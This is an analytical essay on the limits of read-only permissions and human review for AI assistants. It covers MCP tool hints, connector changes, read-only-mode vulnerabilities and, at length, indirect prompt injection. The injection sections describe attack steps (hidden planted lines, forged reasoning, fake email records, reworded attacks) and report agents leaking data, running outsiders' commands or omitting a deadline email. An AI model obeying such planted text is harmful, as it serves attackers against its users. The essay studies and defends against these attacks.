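# When read-only access and human review stop making AI tools harmless

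## The two criteria and what each one promises

Organisations usually rate an AI tool's risk before adopting it, and they tend to give a low rating if the tool can only read data or if a person checks its work before anything happens. For example, an office assistant might search a company's mail and shared documents, browse the web and draft answers to a manager's questions, such as when a supply contract runs out. The company's security team reasons that the assistant "only reads", so it cannot delete a file, pay an invoice or send a message, and that "a person checks everything", because an employee reads every draft before using it. The team approves the assistant after a short review and moves on to tools that look more dangerous.

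Both statements about the assistant may be true, but whether they justify the low rating depends on which kinds of harm each one rules out. That depends on what the assistant does between receiving the question and answering it.

### How such an assistant works

These systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. The model can only write on its own, but it becomes an agent when it works in steps, choosing and calling tools until a task is done. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input.

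A tool call is a single request from the model to a program, such as a search, a file read or a web fetch. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, the surrounding software runs the program, and the result comes back to the model as text. Email, web pages and the user's instructions therefore all reach the model as text. This makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone plants text in a document or web page, and the model treats it as an instruction.

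One question can set off many tool calls. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help preparing for a meeting. The assistant may check the calendar, look for recent chat messages and related emails, and read documents from an online drive, but the user sees only the question and the answer.

A connector is a link that lets an assistant use another service, such as email or a document store. Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365* describes one that closely matches the mail-and-documents half of the office assistant. It lets Claude search Outlook mail, SharePoint and OneDrive files, and Teams chats. Many connectors rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard AI assistants use to discover and call outside tools. Anthropic created MCP and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December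 2025. At that point Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, counted 10,000 active servers, the programs that offer tools through the standard. By August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, ChatGPT users were generating 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January.

### Read-only access

Read-only access is permission to retrieve data from a system without changing anything in it. The permission applies to one system at a time, and in a well-built product something other than the model enforces it. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* lists separate Microsoft permissions for reading mail (Mail.Read) and sending it (Mail.Send), and an administrator can revoke either. If a company grants only Mail.Read, Microsoft's servers refuse every attempt to send mail, no matter what the model has read or how it misbehaves.

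Read-only access protects integrity, the security engineer's word for data staying as its owners left it. Confidentiality is a separate property, and read-only access doesn't limit where data goes after it leaves the system or what people do with the answer. Every read makes a copy. According to Anthropic, stored chats that use the Microsoft connector keep the results of tool calls, and when a user shares a chat, the other people in it see answers that draw on those results, but not the results themselves. A manager who shares a chat can therefore pass on the substance of a confidential email to a colleague who had no access to it, without changing anything in the mailbox.

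Read-only access can still be broad. The same connector has the same permissions as the user, so it can search every SharePoint site, shared drive and shared mailbox that the employee can open. An administrator can switch off whole categories, such as email, but Anthropic offers no way to limit the connector to chosen SharePoint sites. Reading in bulk can also do damage. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), mentions agents that disrupt outside systems by making too many requests.

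The setting can also change after a company approves the tool. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365* said that Claude could not modify a user's data: "The integration is read-only." The current version says that, for work accounts, this depends on whether an administrator has enabled write tools. From 9 December 2026, Anthropic will turn on the write tools that are still blocked by default, unless an administrator has blocked them, and will require approval for their use. A company that approved the connector because it was read-only may therefore soon have one that can modify users' data.

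### Human review

Human review means that a person must approve an AI tool's action or output before it takes effect. For actions, this is usually an approval prompt, a dialog where the user allows or refuses one step. For output, someone reads the draft. In one of IMDA's case studies, staff at the accounting firm PwC's Singapore office treat the report sections that its agents write as first drafts and check them for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on them.

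"A person checks everything" can describe quite different arrangements. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes and the human operates: a person approves every action.
- The agent and the human collaborate: a person approves significant steps, such as a write to a database.
- The agent operates and the human approves: a person steps in only at critical points or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
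- The agent operates and the human observes: nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the record afterwards.

The last of these does not meet the definition of human review because the action has already taken effect. A company may well describe any of the other three as having a human in the loop.

Human review protects only as far as the reviewer sees the relevant facts, can judge them, has time to do so and is free to refuse. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply stating that the supply contract ends on 30 June. The employee sees the date in the draft, but checking it requires the contract and perhaps a later amendment that the search never returned. Showing the reviewer more is only a partial remedy. IMDA sensibly advises designers to keep approval requests short and clear and to avoid long logs, but a short request leaves the reviewer dependent on whatever the summary contains.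 *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, has a similar difficulty. When an agent hands a decision to a person, AWS wants that person to have enough information to decide "without reinvestigating the situation from scratch", but the information comes from the agent whose judgement is in doubt.

Reviewers' expertise also matters. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to tell whether the code is sound. It also suggests that organisations track how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. Very quick answers may point to fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to follow automated suggestions too readily. A low rejection rate may point to rubber-stamping, but it may also mean that the tool is nearly always right.

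A reviewer's freedom to refuse depends partly on the system's design and partly on management. IMDA recommends that a system deny an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable, so that a missing response is never treated as approval. No software setting helps an employee whose manager counts finished replies per hour, because every refusal lowers that count.

Read-only status is often the reason for dropping human review, so the office assistant may not have the two layers of protection that the security team's reasoning suggests. When connected to a personal Microsoft account, Anthropic's Claude asks by default before it sends or changes anything, but it searches and reads without asking. The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not require developers to build any particular dialog.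 In a post on how tools are described, the protocol's maintainers give "skip the confirmation dialog" as an example of what an application may do with a tool marked read-only.

So nobody approves the assistant's searches or page visits, and the only review is of the draft at the end. The Chinese technology company Tencent sets a somewhat different rule for its coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases. CodeBuddy may read files and directory listings without approval but needs approval for network requests. Tencent evidently regards fetching a web page as a different kind of act from opening a local file.

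### Three routes to harm

An AI tool can do harm by changing a system, by disclosing data to someone who has no right to it, or by influencing a decision. The two criteria protect against some of these harms better than others.

| Route to harm | Example with the office assistant | Read-only access | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a system | It deletes a folder or pays a false invoice | Closes the route for every system it applies to | Adds a second barrier where the tool can write: a person can refuse the change |
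| Disclosing data | Part of a confidential email reaches an outsider | Rules out sending through the mail or chat system; leaves other channels open | Can stop a draft that contains the secret, if the reviewer recognises it; does not cover searches and page visits that ran without approval |
| Influencing a decision | A wrong end date leads the manager to miss the notice period | Does not address it | Is the main barrier, and works only if the reviewer notices the error |

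Read-only access fully covers one of the three routes. Human review can in principle cover all three, but on the second and third it depends on what one person happens to notice. The routes can also combine. If the assistant gives the manager a false account of a supplier's bank details, the manager may change the payment record by hand. The assistant has then altered a system through the manager, despite having no write permission itself.

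A tool's place in the table also depends on the tools used alongside it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out that a mail-search tool, for example, is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on what other tools the agent has in the same session. An agent that follows a planted instruction has few ways to send data out with mail search alone, but it has more with a web browser, which the company can add months after approving mail search.

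### What the criteria do achieve

The criteria are still reasonable. Read-only access rules out the actions that are hardest to undo. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. An attacker who gains complete control of a read-only assistant still cannot use its permissions to empty the mailbox. No instruction to the model could provide as strong a guarantee, and IMDA recommends this kind of control because a tool layer that permits only reading is more dependable than prompting the agent not to write.

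Engineers who know the weaknesses of agents separate reading from writing themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation cites an agent system at GitHub that runs its MCP server read-only and sends every write through a separate job with its own permissions. A gateway also controls which tools an agent can see.

Human review stops some errors, most plausibly those visible in the item under review, such as a reply to the wrong customer or a payment to an unknown supplier. It works better when the company has decided in advance which actions deserve attention. Dayos, a Singapore automation company in IMDA's collection, scored every type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it may read logs, query connected systems and propose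 a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The design is sensible, but IMDA does not report how many faulty fixes engineers rejected, so its effect on errors remains unmeasured.

### Two frameworks that sort tools this way

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* includes the two criteria in its four categories, called scopes, and illustrates each scope with the task of arranging a meeting. A Scope 1 assistant searches calendars and reports when people are free, but cannot book anything. A Scope 2 assistant suggests a time, and a person must approve it before the invitations go out. A Scope 3 assistant books the meeting itself when asked. A Scope 4 assistant finds in one meeting's notes that people agreed to hold another, and schedules it without being asked. Security requirements increase with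 each scope, so read-only tools have the fewest and tools that need human approval to act have the next fewest.

In its governance guidance, AWS writes that systems in Scope 1, the lowest step, still need governance, but that "risk is limited because the system can't take direct action". This counts only the first of the three routes to harm. AWS's test for separating Scope 2 from Scope 3 has the same focus. A system belongs in Scope 3 or higher if it can modify anything without a person's explicit approval of that specific action. An assistant could therefore leak a contract and stay below Scope 3, because disclosure need not modify anything in the company's systems.

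The office assistant does not fit the matrix well. AWS describes Scope 1 systems as following fixed paths, but the assistant picks its own searches and web pages, and AWS lists the dynamic choice of tools as a mark of Scope 3. A security team that looks only at write permissions will still put the assistant in Scope 1. AWS asks for input validation even at that level, and for stronger protection of an agent's memory as the data becomes more sensitive, but sensitive data alone does not move a tool into a higher scope.

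IMDA makes a narrower claim for read-only access: an agent that can only read from a database "cannot impact the database". This is correct, and IMDA does not claim that read-only access makes the whole tool harmless. It lists access to sensitive data and access to external systems as separate risk factors. An agent with external access can leak data by sending it to outside services, and one that reads the open web is exposed to untrusted content. The office assistant scores low for its ability to change things but high on both of the other factors. In both of IMDA's examples of a software agent with a small range of action, the agent has neither write access nor web access.

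IMDA's approach to human review assumes that designers can tell in advance where harm will occur. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every agent is impractical at scale, so it concentrates approval at checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its normal work. Designers can usually anticipate the harm from a payment or a deletion. But an answer about a supply contract that contains a wrong date looks like every other answer the assistant gives, so these checkpoints would not flag it.

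## When the read-only label does not match what the tool can do

Suppose the company gives the office assistant another connector, which looks up contracts in a database, and the connector's maker has marked all its tools read-only. Microsoft's servers enforce the mailbox's read-only limit, so it holds even if a tool contains a mistake or its maker was dishonest. The contract connector's label is only a declared limit. Nothing checks it when a tool runs, so it doesn't protect against either problem.

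### The four hints

MCP has had a standard form for such declarations since March 2025. A server's maker can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, and the client (the application the assistant runs in) can read them before the model calls any tools.

| Hint | Question | Default if the maker leaves it out | What a client may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation dialog |
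| Destructive | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | If yes, warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same inputs? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside parties, such as websites? | Yes | If yes, check the results for untrusted content |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. A client should assume that a tool without hints can change things, destroy things and reach the outside world. However, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge in their post on the hints that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults. The defaults also give tool makers a reason to use the read-only hint, because it can spare their users a dialog.

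Many makers still leave the hints out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26% of the tools had none. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 59% of the 2,766 tools in a random sample from the registry. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, leaving 82% with none.

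When makers fill in the hints, they often label the tool read-only. At least 53% of the tools in the census had that label, or 26% excluding the largest publisher, while only 3% were labeled as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov did not run any of the tools, so their figures cannot show how many of the read-only labels are false.

The closest evidence is about tools' written descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares descriptions with the underlying code and reports at least one mismatch in 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35%. That figure doesn't measure how often read-only labels are false, since a description can be wrong in many harmless ways and the mismatches were concentrated in a fairly small group of servers. But it suggests that many makers don't keep their descriptions consistent with what their tools do.

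### The debate over hints

The objection to the hints dates from their original review, when MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers.

The protocol's designers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, adds that clients should never rely on hints from an untrusted server when deciding how to use a tool.

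According to the maintainers, most clients treat any installed tool as trusted. This largely defeats the rule. Once someone at the company has installed the contract connector, its maker's label may be enough to turn off the approval prompt.

The maintainers write that the hints "aren't enforcement" and that a server can carry the read-only hint and delete files anyway. For a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which the tool runs. Risk also depends on the whole session. Even when every label is accurate, the tools can combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

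Hints are still useful to a company that runs its own servers, because it knows who wrote them. An automated policy can also use them, and it can tolerate some wrong labels if it checks other signals. The maintainers say that developers of autonomous agents find confirmation dialogs a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than exist today.

By April 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed six open proposals to change the hints, including one for labels about trust and data sensitivity. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the four existing hints in the July revision.

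More labels would not answer Spahr-Summers's objection, since they would come from the same makers. The maintainers propose a test for any new label. If its usefulness depends on its being true, it belongs in the authorization system or the software that runs the tool, not among the hints. A security team that approves a connector because it is labeled read-only depends on that label being true, so by this test it needs more than a hint.

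### Limits that another system enforces

Real enforcement comes from a system that the tool's maker does not control. For the contract connector, the simplest method is to give it a database account without write rights. The database then rejects any change, including one that the connector's code attempts by mistake.

A restricted access token does the same job for an online service. The token is a credential that the connector sends with each request, and it carries a list of permissions, called scopes. Under the current MCP specification, a server may also use the token to decide which tools to offer, so it might not offer the write tools to a model with only read permissions.

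A network rule limits which addresses the tool can contact. It matters even for a tool that cannot write, because a web request can carry data out.

Many products offer a "read-only mode" that is weaker than any of these. The tool itself inspects each request and tries to block those that would change something. AWS publishes an MCP server of this kind for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In September 2026, AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, that the server's list of forbidden inputs was incomplete. An attacker might have been able to modify data despite the read-only setting by planting text in material that a user's session processed.

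Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a worse flaw in the same server's default read-only mode that might let an attacker run commands on the machine hosting the database. The flaw affected only self-managed databases where the server's account had unusually powerful rights. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws.

In both bulletins, AWS calls a dedicated database account with only the necessary rights "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit whatever query reaches it. It recommends keeping the filter as a second layer. AWS is right to rely on permissions first, because the database only has to check what the account may do, while a filter has to detect every harmful request from its text. Permissions can still fail if administrators grant too many of them, and AWS warns against connecting the server as a superuser, an account that can do almost anything.

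Another developer has had the same problem as AWS. *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an MCP database server that also failed to enforce its read-only mode properly.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar flaw in its check for read-only commands. According to the advisory text in *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, errors in how the program interpreted commands let an attacker bypass the check and run arbitrary code. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory appeared in December 2025, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), but those who updated by hand still had to install it. Until they did, the check could have worked on one employee's computer and been open to bypass on a colleague's.

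### Changes after approval

An accurate label can also become wrong within a month of approval if the vendor changes the tool. For *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, PromptArmor, which sells AI risk monitoring, tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them (37%). Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10. Slack's went from 1 permission scope to 34. According to PromptArmor, such changes rarely came with a notice or a new request for consent.

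PromptArmor has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, and its 37% figure includes changes as small as a reworded tool description. Changes from read-only to write access were much rarer. Twenty-one connectors that had been entirely read-only gained tools that could create, edit or delete content, and 12 existing tools went from read-only to write-capable. Those 21 connectors are less than 1% of the connectors in the study, although many of the others could already write. The risk is small for one connector over six weeks, but a company that has dozens of connectors and reviews them yearly should expect to miss some changes.

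If the company's token has only read permissions, the service will reject a new write tool's changes until someone grants write access. But if the token already has write permissions that the old tools never used, the new tool will work immediately. The token's permissions therefore matter more than the current list of tools, because they also limit tools the vendor has not yet written.

MCP gives clients some help in noticing when a server's list of tools changes. A server that supports change notices should send them to clients that have subscribed. Since July 2026, servers must also state with each list how long a client can treat its copy as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A client can therefore learn of a new tool quickly, but the freshness time only determines when to fetch the list again and doesn't send the new tool to a security team for review.

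Demand is also moving towards tools that act. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and "action tools", which directly modify something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

These are shares of downloads, and only 36% of published tools were action tools. The download figures cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. They also leave out the ready-made connectors that users add inside a chatbot, which many offices would use instead. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The direction is clear enough, but the 65% is not an estimate of how often agents change things.

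Stein also found that more than half of the servers had at least one action tool, so a company that installs a server for its search function will often get write tools as well. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. A read-only label hardly fits such a tool, because a browser that can open a supplier's page can also submit the order form on it.

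### What a buyer would have to verify

For the contract connector, the security team would first ignore the hints and read the permissions on the account or token the connector uses. It would then use the same credential, outside the connector, to attempt a harmless change in a test copy of the database. If the attempt fails, the database is enforcing the limit. If the team tested through the connector instead, the change might be blocked only by the connector's own filter, which is the part that broke in AWS's server.

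The team would also need to list every other tool in the same session, including any browser or command line, and the addresses those tools can contact. It should check the installed version against published advisories. If the vendor hosts the connector, the team usually cannot inspect the code or control its version, but it can still see which permissions employees grant.

How often to repeat the checks depends on who can change the access being checked. The company controls its own database accounts, so it can recheck them whenever an administrator alters them. Token permissions need rechecking whenever a connector requests more or a vendor changes a default, as Anthropic will do with its Microsoft 365 write tools on 9 December.

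The vendor can change the list of tools at any time, so only software can keep up with the changes. The client, or a gateway in front of it, would compare each new list with the approved copy and block added or altered tools until someone has reviewed them. A company that cannot automate this could compare the lists by hand every month, but a new write tool might then be in use for weeks before anyone noticed. That delay is tolerable only if the tool's credential does not permit writing.

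## How instructions planted in documents and web pages take over a reading tool

If the contract connector's database account is read-only, nobody can alter the database through it. But the connector, the mail search and the web browser all pass text to the model, and outsiders write much of that text. Anyone can attempt prompt injection by putting instructions in an email to the company or on their own website, without any other access to the company's systems.

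### From a question to a takeover

Suppose the manager asks when the supply contract runs out. The supplier's website has a page of contract terms, and someone has added a line to it addressed to AI assistants. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The software sends the manager's question to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt.
2. The model writes a tool call to fetch the supplier's page.
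3. The browser tool returns the page's text, including the planted line. A person viewing the page might never see that line, because it can be in white letters on a white background or in a part of the file that browsers do not display.
4. The software adds the page's text to the earlier material and sends the model everything as one continuous sequence.
5. The model continues the sequence. If it treats the planted line as a request, its next tool call or its answer serves the attacker.

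None of these steps needs write access. The attack enters through the fetch, an ordinary read that many products run without asking. Removing the write tools only reduces what the attacker can obtain. The planted line can still affect which files the assistant searches next, which pages it opens and what it tells the manager, and that may be enough to send data out or slant an answer. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in tests with simulated users that seller-written text could steer an assistant's recommendations without the assistant gaining any new permissions.

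*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario close to the office assistant's work. A user asks for a check of urgent emails, and a marketing email in the inbox contains a planted instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A read-only mailbox would stop the assistant from marking the email as read but not from leaving it out, and a user who relied on the summary would still miss the deadline.

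Researchers call this kind of attack indirect because the instruction arrives in material the model retrieves, whereas in a direct attack the user types it.

### Why labels on the text do not stop it

Developers use hidden tags to tell the model who wrote each part of the text, dividing it into roles such as the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and tool output. Training is supposed to teach the model to follow the user's text and to treat tool output only as information.

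*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether the tags determine how a model represents the text. The researchers built "role probes", simple classifiers that take the numbers a model computes while processing text and estimate which role the model has assigned to it. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text, wrapped in each of five tags in turn, because a probe trained on ordinary conversations could have learned to recognise how users write instead of how the model registers the tag.

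Ye and colleagues then took 200 real conversations and relabeled the users' messages as tool output. Across four models, the probes' estimate that this was user text stayed between 76% and 88%, when it should have fallen to nearly zero if the tags determined the role. The estimate for tool output never passed 20%. The models still registered text that sounded like a user as coming from one, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

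The confusion also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers wrapped one command, to upload a secret file, in 212 templates and planted the results in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most.

In another experiment, researchers planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning, which a model normally acts on without question. A planted command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most of the models tested. Adding forged reasoning raised success to 56–70% on all of them. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones, but rewriting the same argument without the model's characteristic style cut success from 61% to 10%.

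Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist prompt injection do so mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and so remain vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Their evidence is good for the four models they probed, which were all open and of moderate size. A template that makes a command register as user text might also make it more persuasive in some other way, but the probe's estimate still predicted attack success among templates that made the same claim about who was speaking. The conclusion is less certain for the newest commercial models, some of which resist most attacks their developers have never seen.

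### False data in place of an instruction

An attacker can also mislead the model without giving it instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, exploit the way tools format their results. An email reaches the model as a record with separate fields. The mail system fills in the sender field, which is normally trustworthy, and the sender writes the body. Conventional software keeps the fields apart by following exact punctuation rules, but a language model follows them only approximately. If an attacker lays out the body to look like a second email, the model may treat it as a real one from whichever sender the attacker names.

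In the supply-contract case, a message from the supplier could include a fake email from the company's own legal department that gives a later end date. If the manager asks what date the lawyers gave, the assistant would report the false one. The assistant would be doing what the manager asked, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands would miss the fake email because it contains none.

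Choi and colleagues made the attack work on commercial products. They told three coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to apply only fixes that a project's maintainers had recommended. The agents ran an outsider's command because a forged comment appeared to come from a maintainer. A crafted product review could also make three browser agents click a "Buy Now" button when the user had only asked for a summary of the reviews. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the attack because it labels the parts of a page with random codes that an attacker cannot predict.

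Approval prompts did not solve the problem. The coding agents asked before running the command, but their explanation repeated the false claim of authorship. Claude in Chrome asked permission to click without specifying what it would click or why. In either case, a reviewer would have had to check the original page to discover the deception.

The researchers compared planted instructions with false data in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, using an agent that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, while false data succeeded in 49.1% of 108. A filter trained to detect prompt injection flagged none of the 108 false-data attacks. A second model, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, allowed 94 and referred 14 to a person, but it gave the right reason for only one of those 14. Strict tracking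 of where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and the attacker has to know how the agent formats its data, which is easy to find out for some products and hard for others. Still, the gap between 0.2% and 49.1% calls for caution in reading results for newer models, because most published tests measure resistance to planted instructions, and a model can score almost perfectly on those while remaining vulnerable to false data.

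### How much success depends on the attacker

The success rate of planted instructions varies enormously with their wording. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, told it to protect the secret and asked it to summarise a web page. They tested each page with and without planted instructions, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret when the instructions were present and kept it when they were absent.

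GPT-4o, now an old model, resisted all ten openly worded types of attack. The researchers then reworded one of them so that the same leak looked like a routine part of the task. The attack's success rate rose from 0% to 100% with the strongest wordings and averaged 40% across eight variants, including the openly worded original. Five of the six models tested showed a similar gap.

Five paraphrases of one strong attack had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, and Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of them would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. New attacks were much harder to find, and 13 newly invented pages failed in all 130 trials. The finished ChatGPT product also resisted in all 48 valid trials, for reasons the researchers could not determine. The study therefore provides little evidence about the risk in today's products, but it shows that a tool can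 resist every attack on a fixed list and still fail every time against a reworded one.

Persistent human attackers are a harder test. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition, described by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

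The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per email would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

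### What 0 successes in 720 attempts shows

The best result for a group of recent models comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, each run ten times on product versions from July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud.

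None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a classifier checks each action in place of the user. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode, which also has an automated check, and 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode, which has no such check.

The true success rate can be above zero even when no attempt succeeds in testing. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence, which is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4% per attempt.

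But the attempts were probably not independent. Ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack on the same task, and a model that resists it once will probably resist it again. In the extreme case, where the scenario alone decides the outcome, the sample is effectively 72 scenarios and the upper bound is about 4%. The right figure lies between that and the bound for independent attempts, depending on how much the outcome varies from run to run.

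Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, so none of the tested models faced attacks tuned to its own weaknesses. An attacker could try variations against Opus 5 itself and keep whichever worked best, and the rule of three gives no limit on how often that would succeed.

The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed, because most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Without auto mode's safeguards, Anthropic's latest models failed in only 0.09% of attempts on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 failures in 2,160 attempts, which leaves almost nothing for auto mode to improve.

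The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in July was probably real, but the test is a weak guide to its size in other products. The 5.83% corresponds to 42 successes, which could have come from as few as five scenarios. All the models used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in either company's own browser extension. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared, which could change them.

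### Newer models

Later models have done better. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had failure rates of about 0.05% against direct attacks and 3.77% against indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

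An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker can try repeatedly. On 1,810 attacks taken from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks came from people outside OpenAI, whereas OpenAI's internal test used an automated attacker that the company also uses in training.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 scenarios, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 2% on the success rate. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. The companies may have used different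 editions of the Gray Swan attacks, so the 2.0% and 8.5% scores can't be reliably ranked.

These are large improvements within a single year, and a company that replaces an old model with a new one reduces its risk. But fixed tests also become easier as developers train against similar attacks. OpenAI has retired two of its older tests because recent models almost always pass them. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition regularly, with new scenarios each time. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

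### Planted instructions on the live web

How often an assistant meets an attack is separate from how often the attack works. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. In 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly equivalent to websites).

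Two other search services brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by aim, and some instructions had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
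| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

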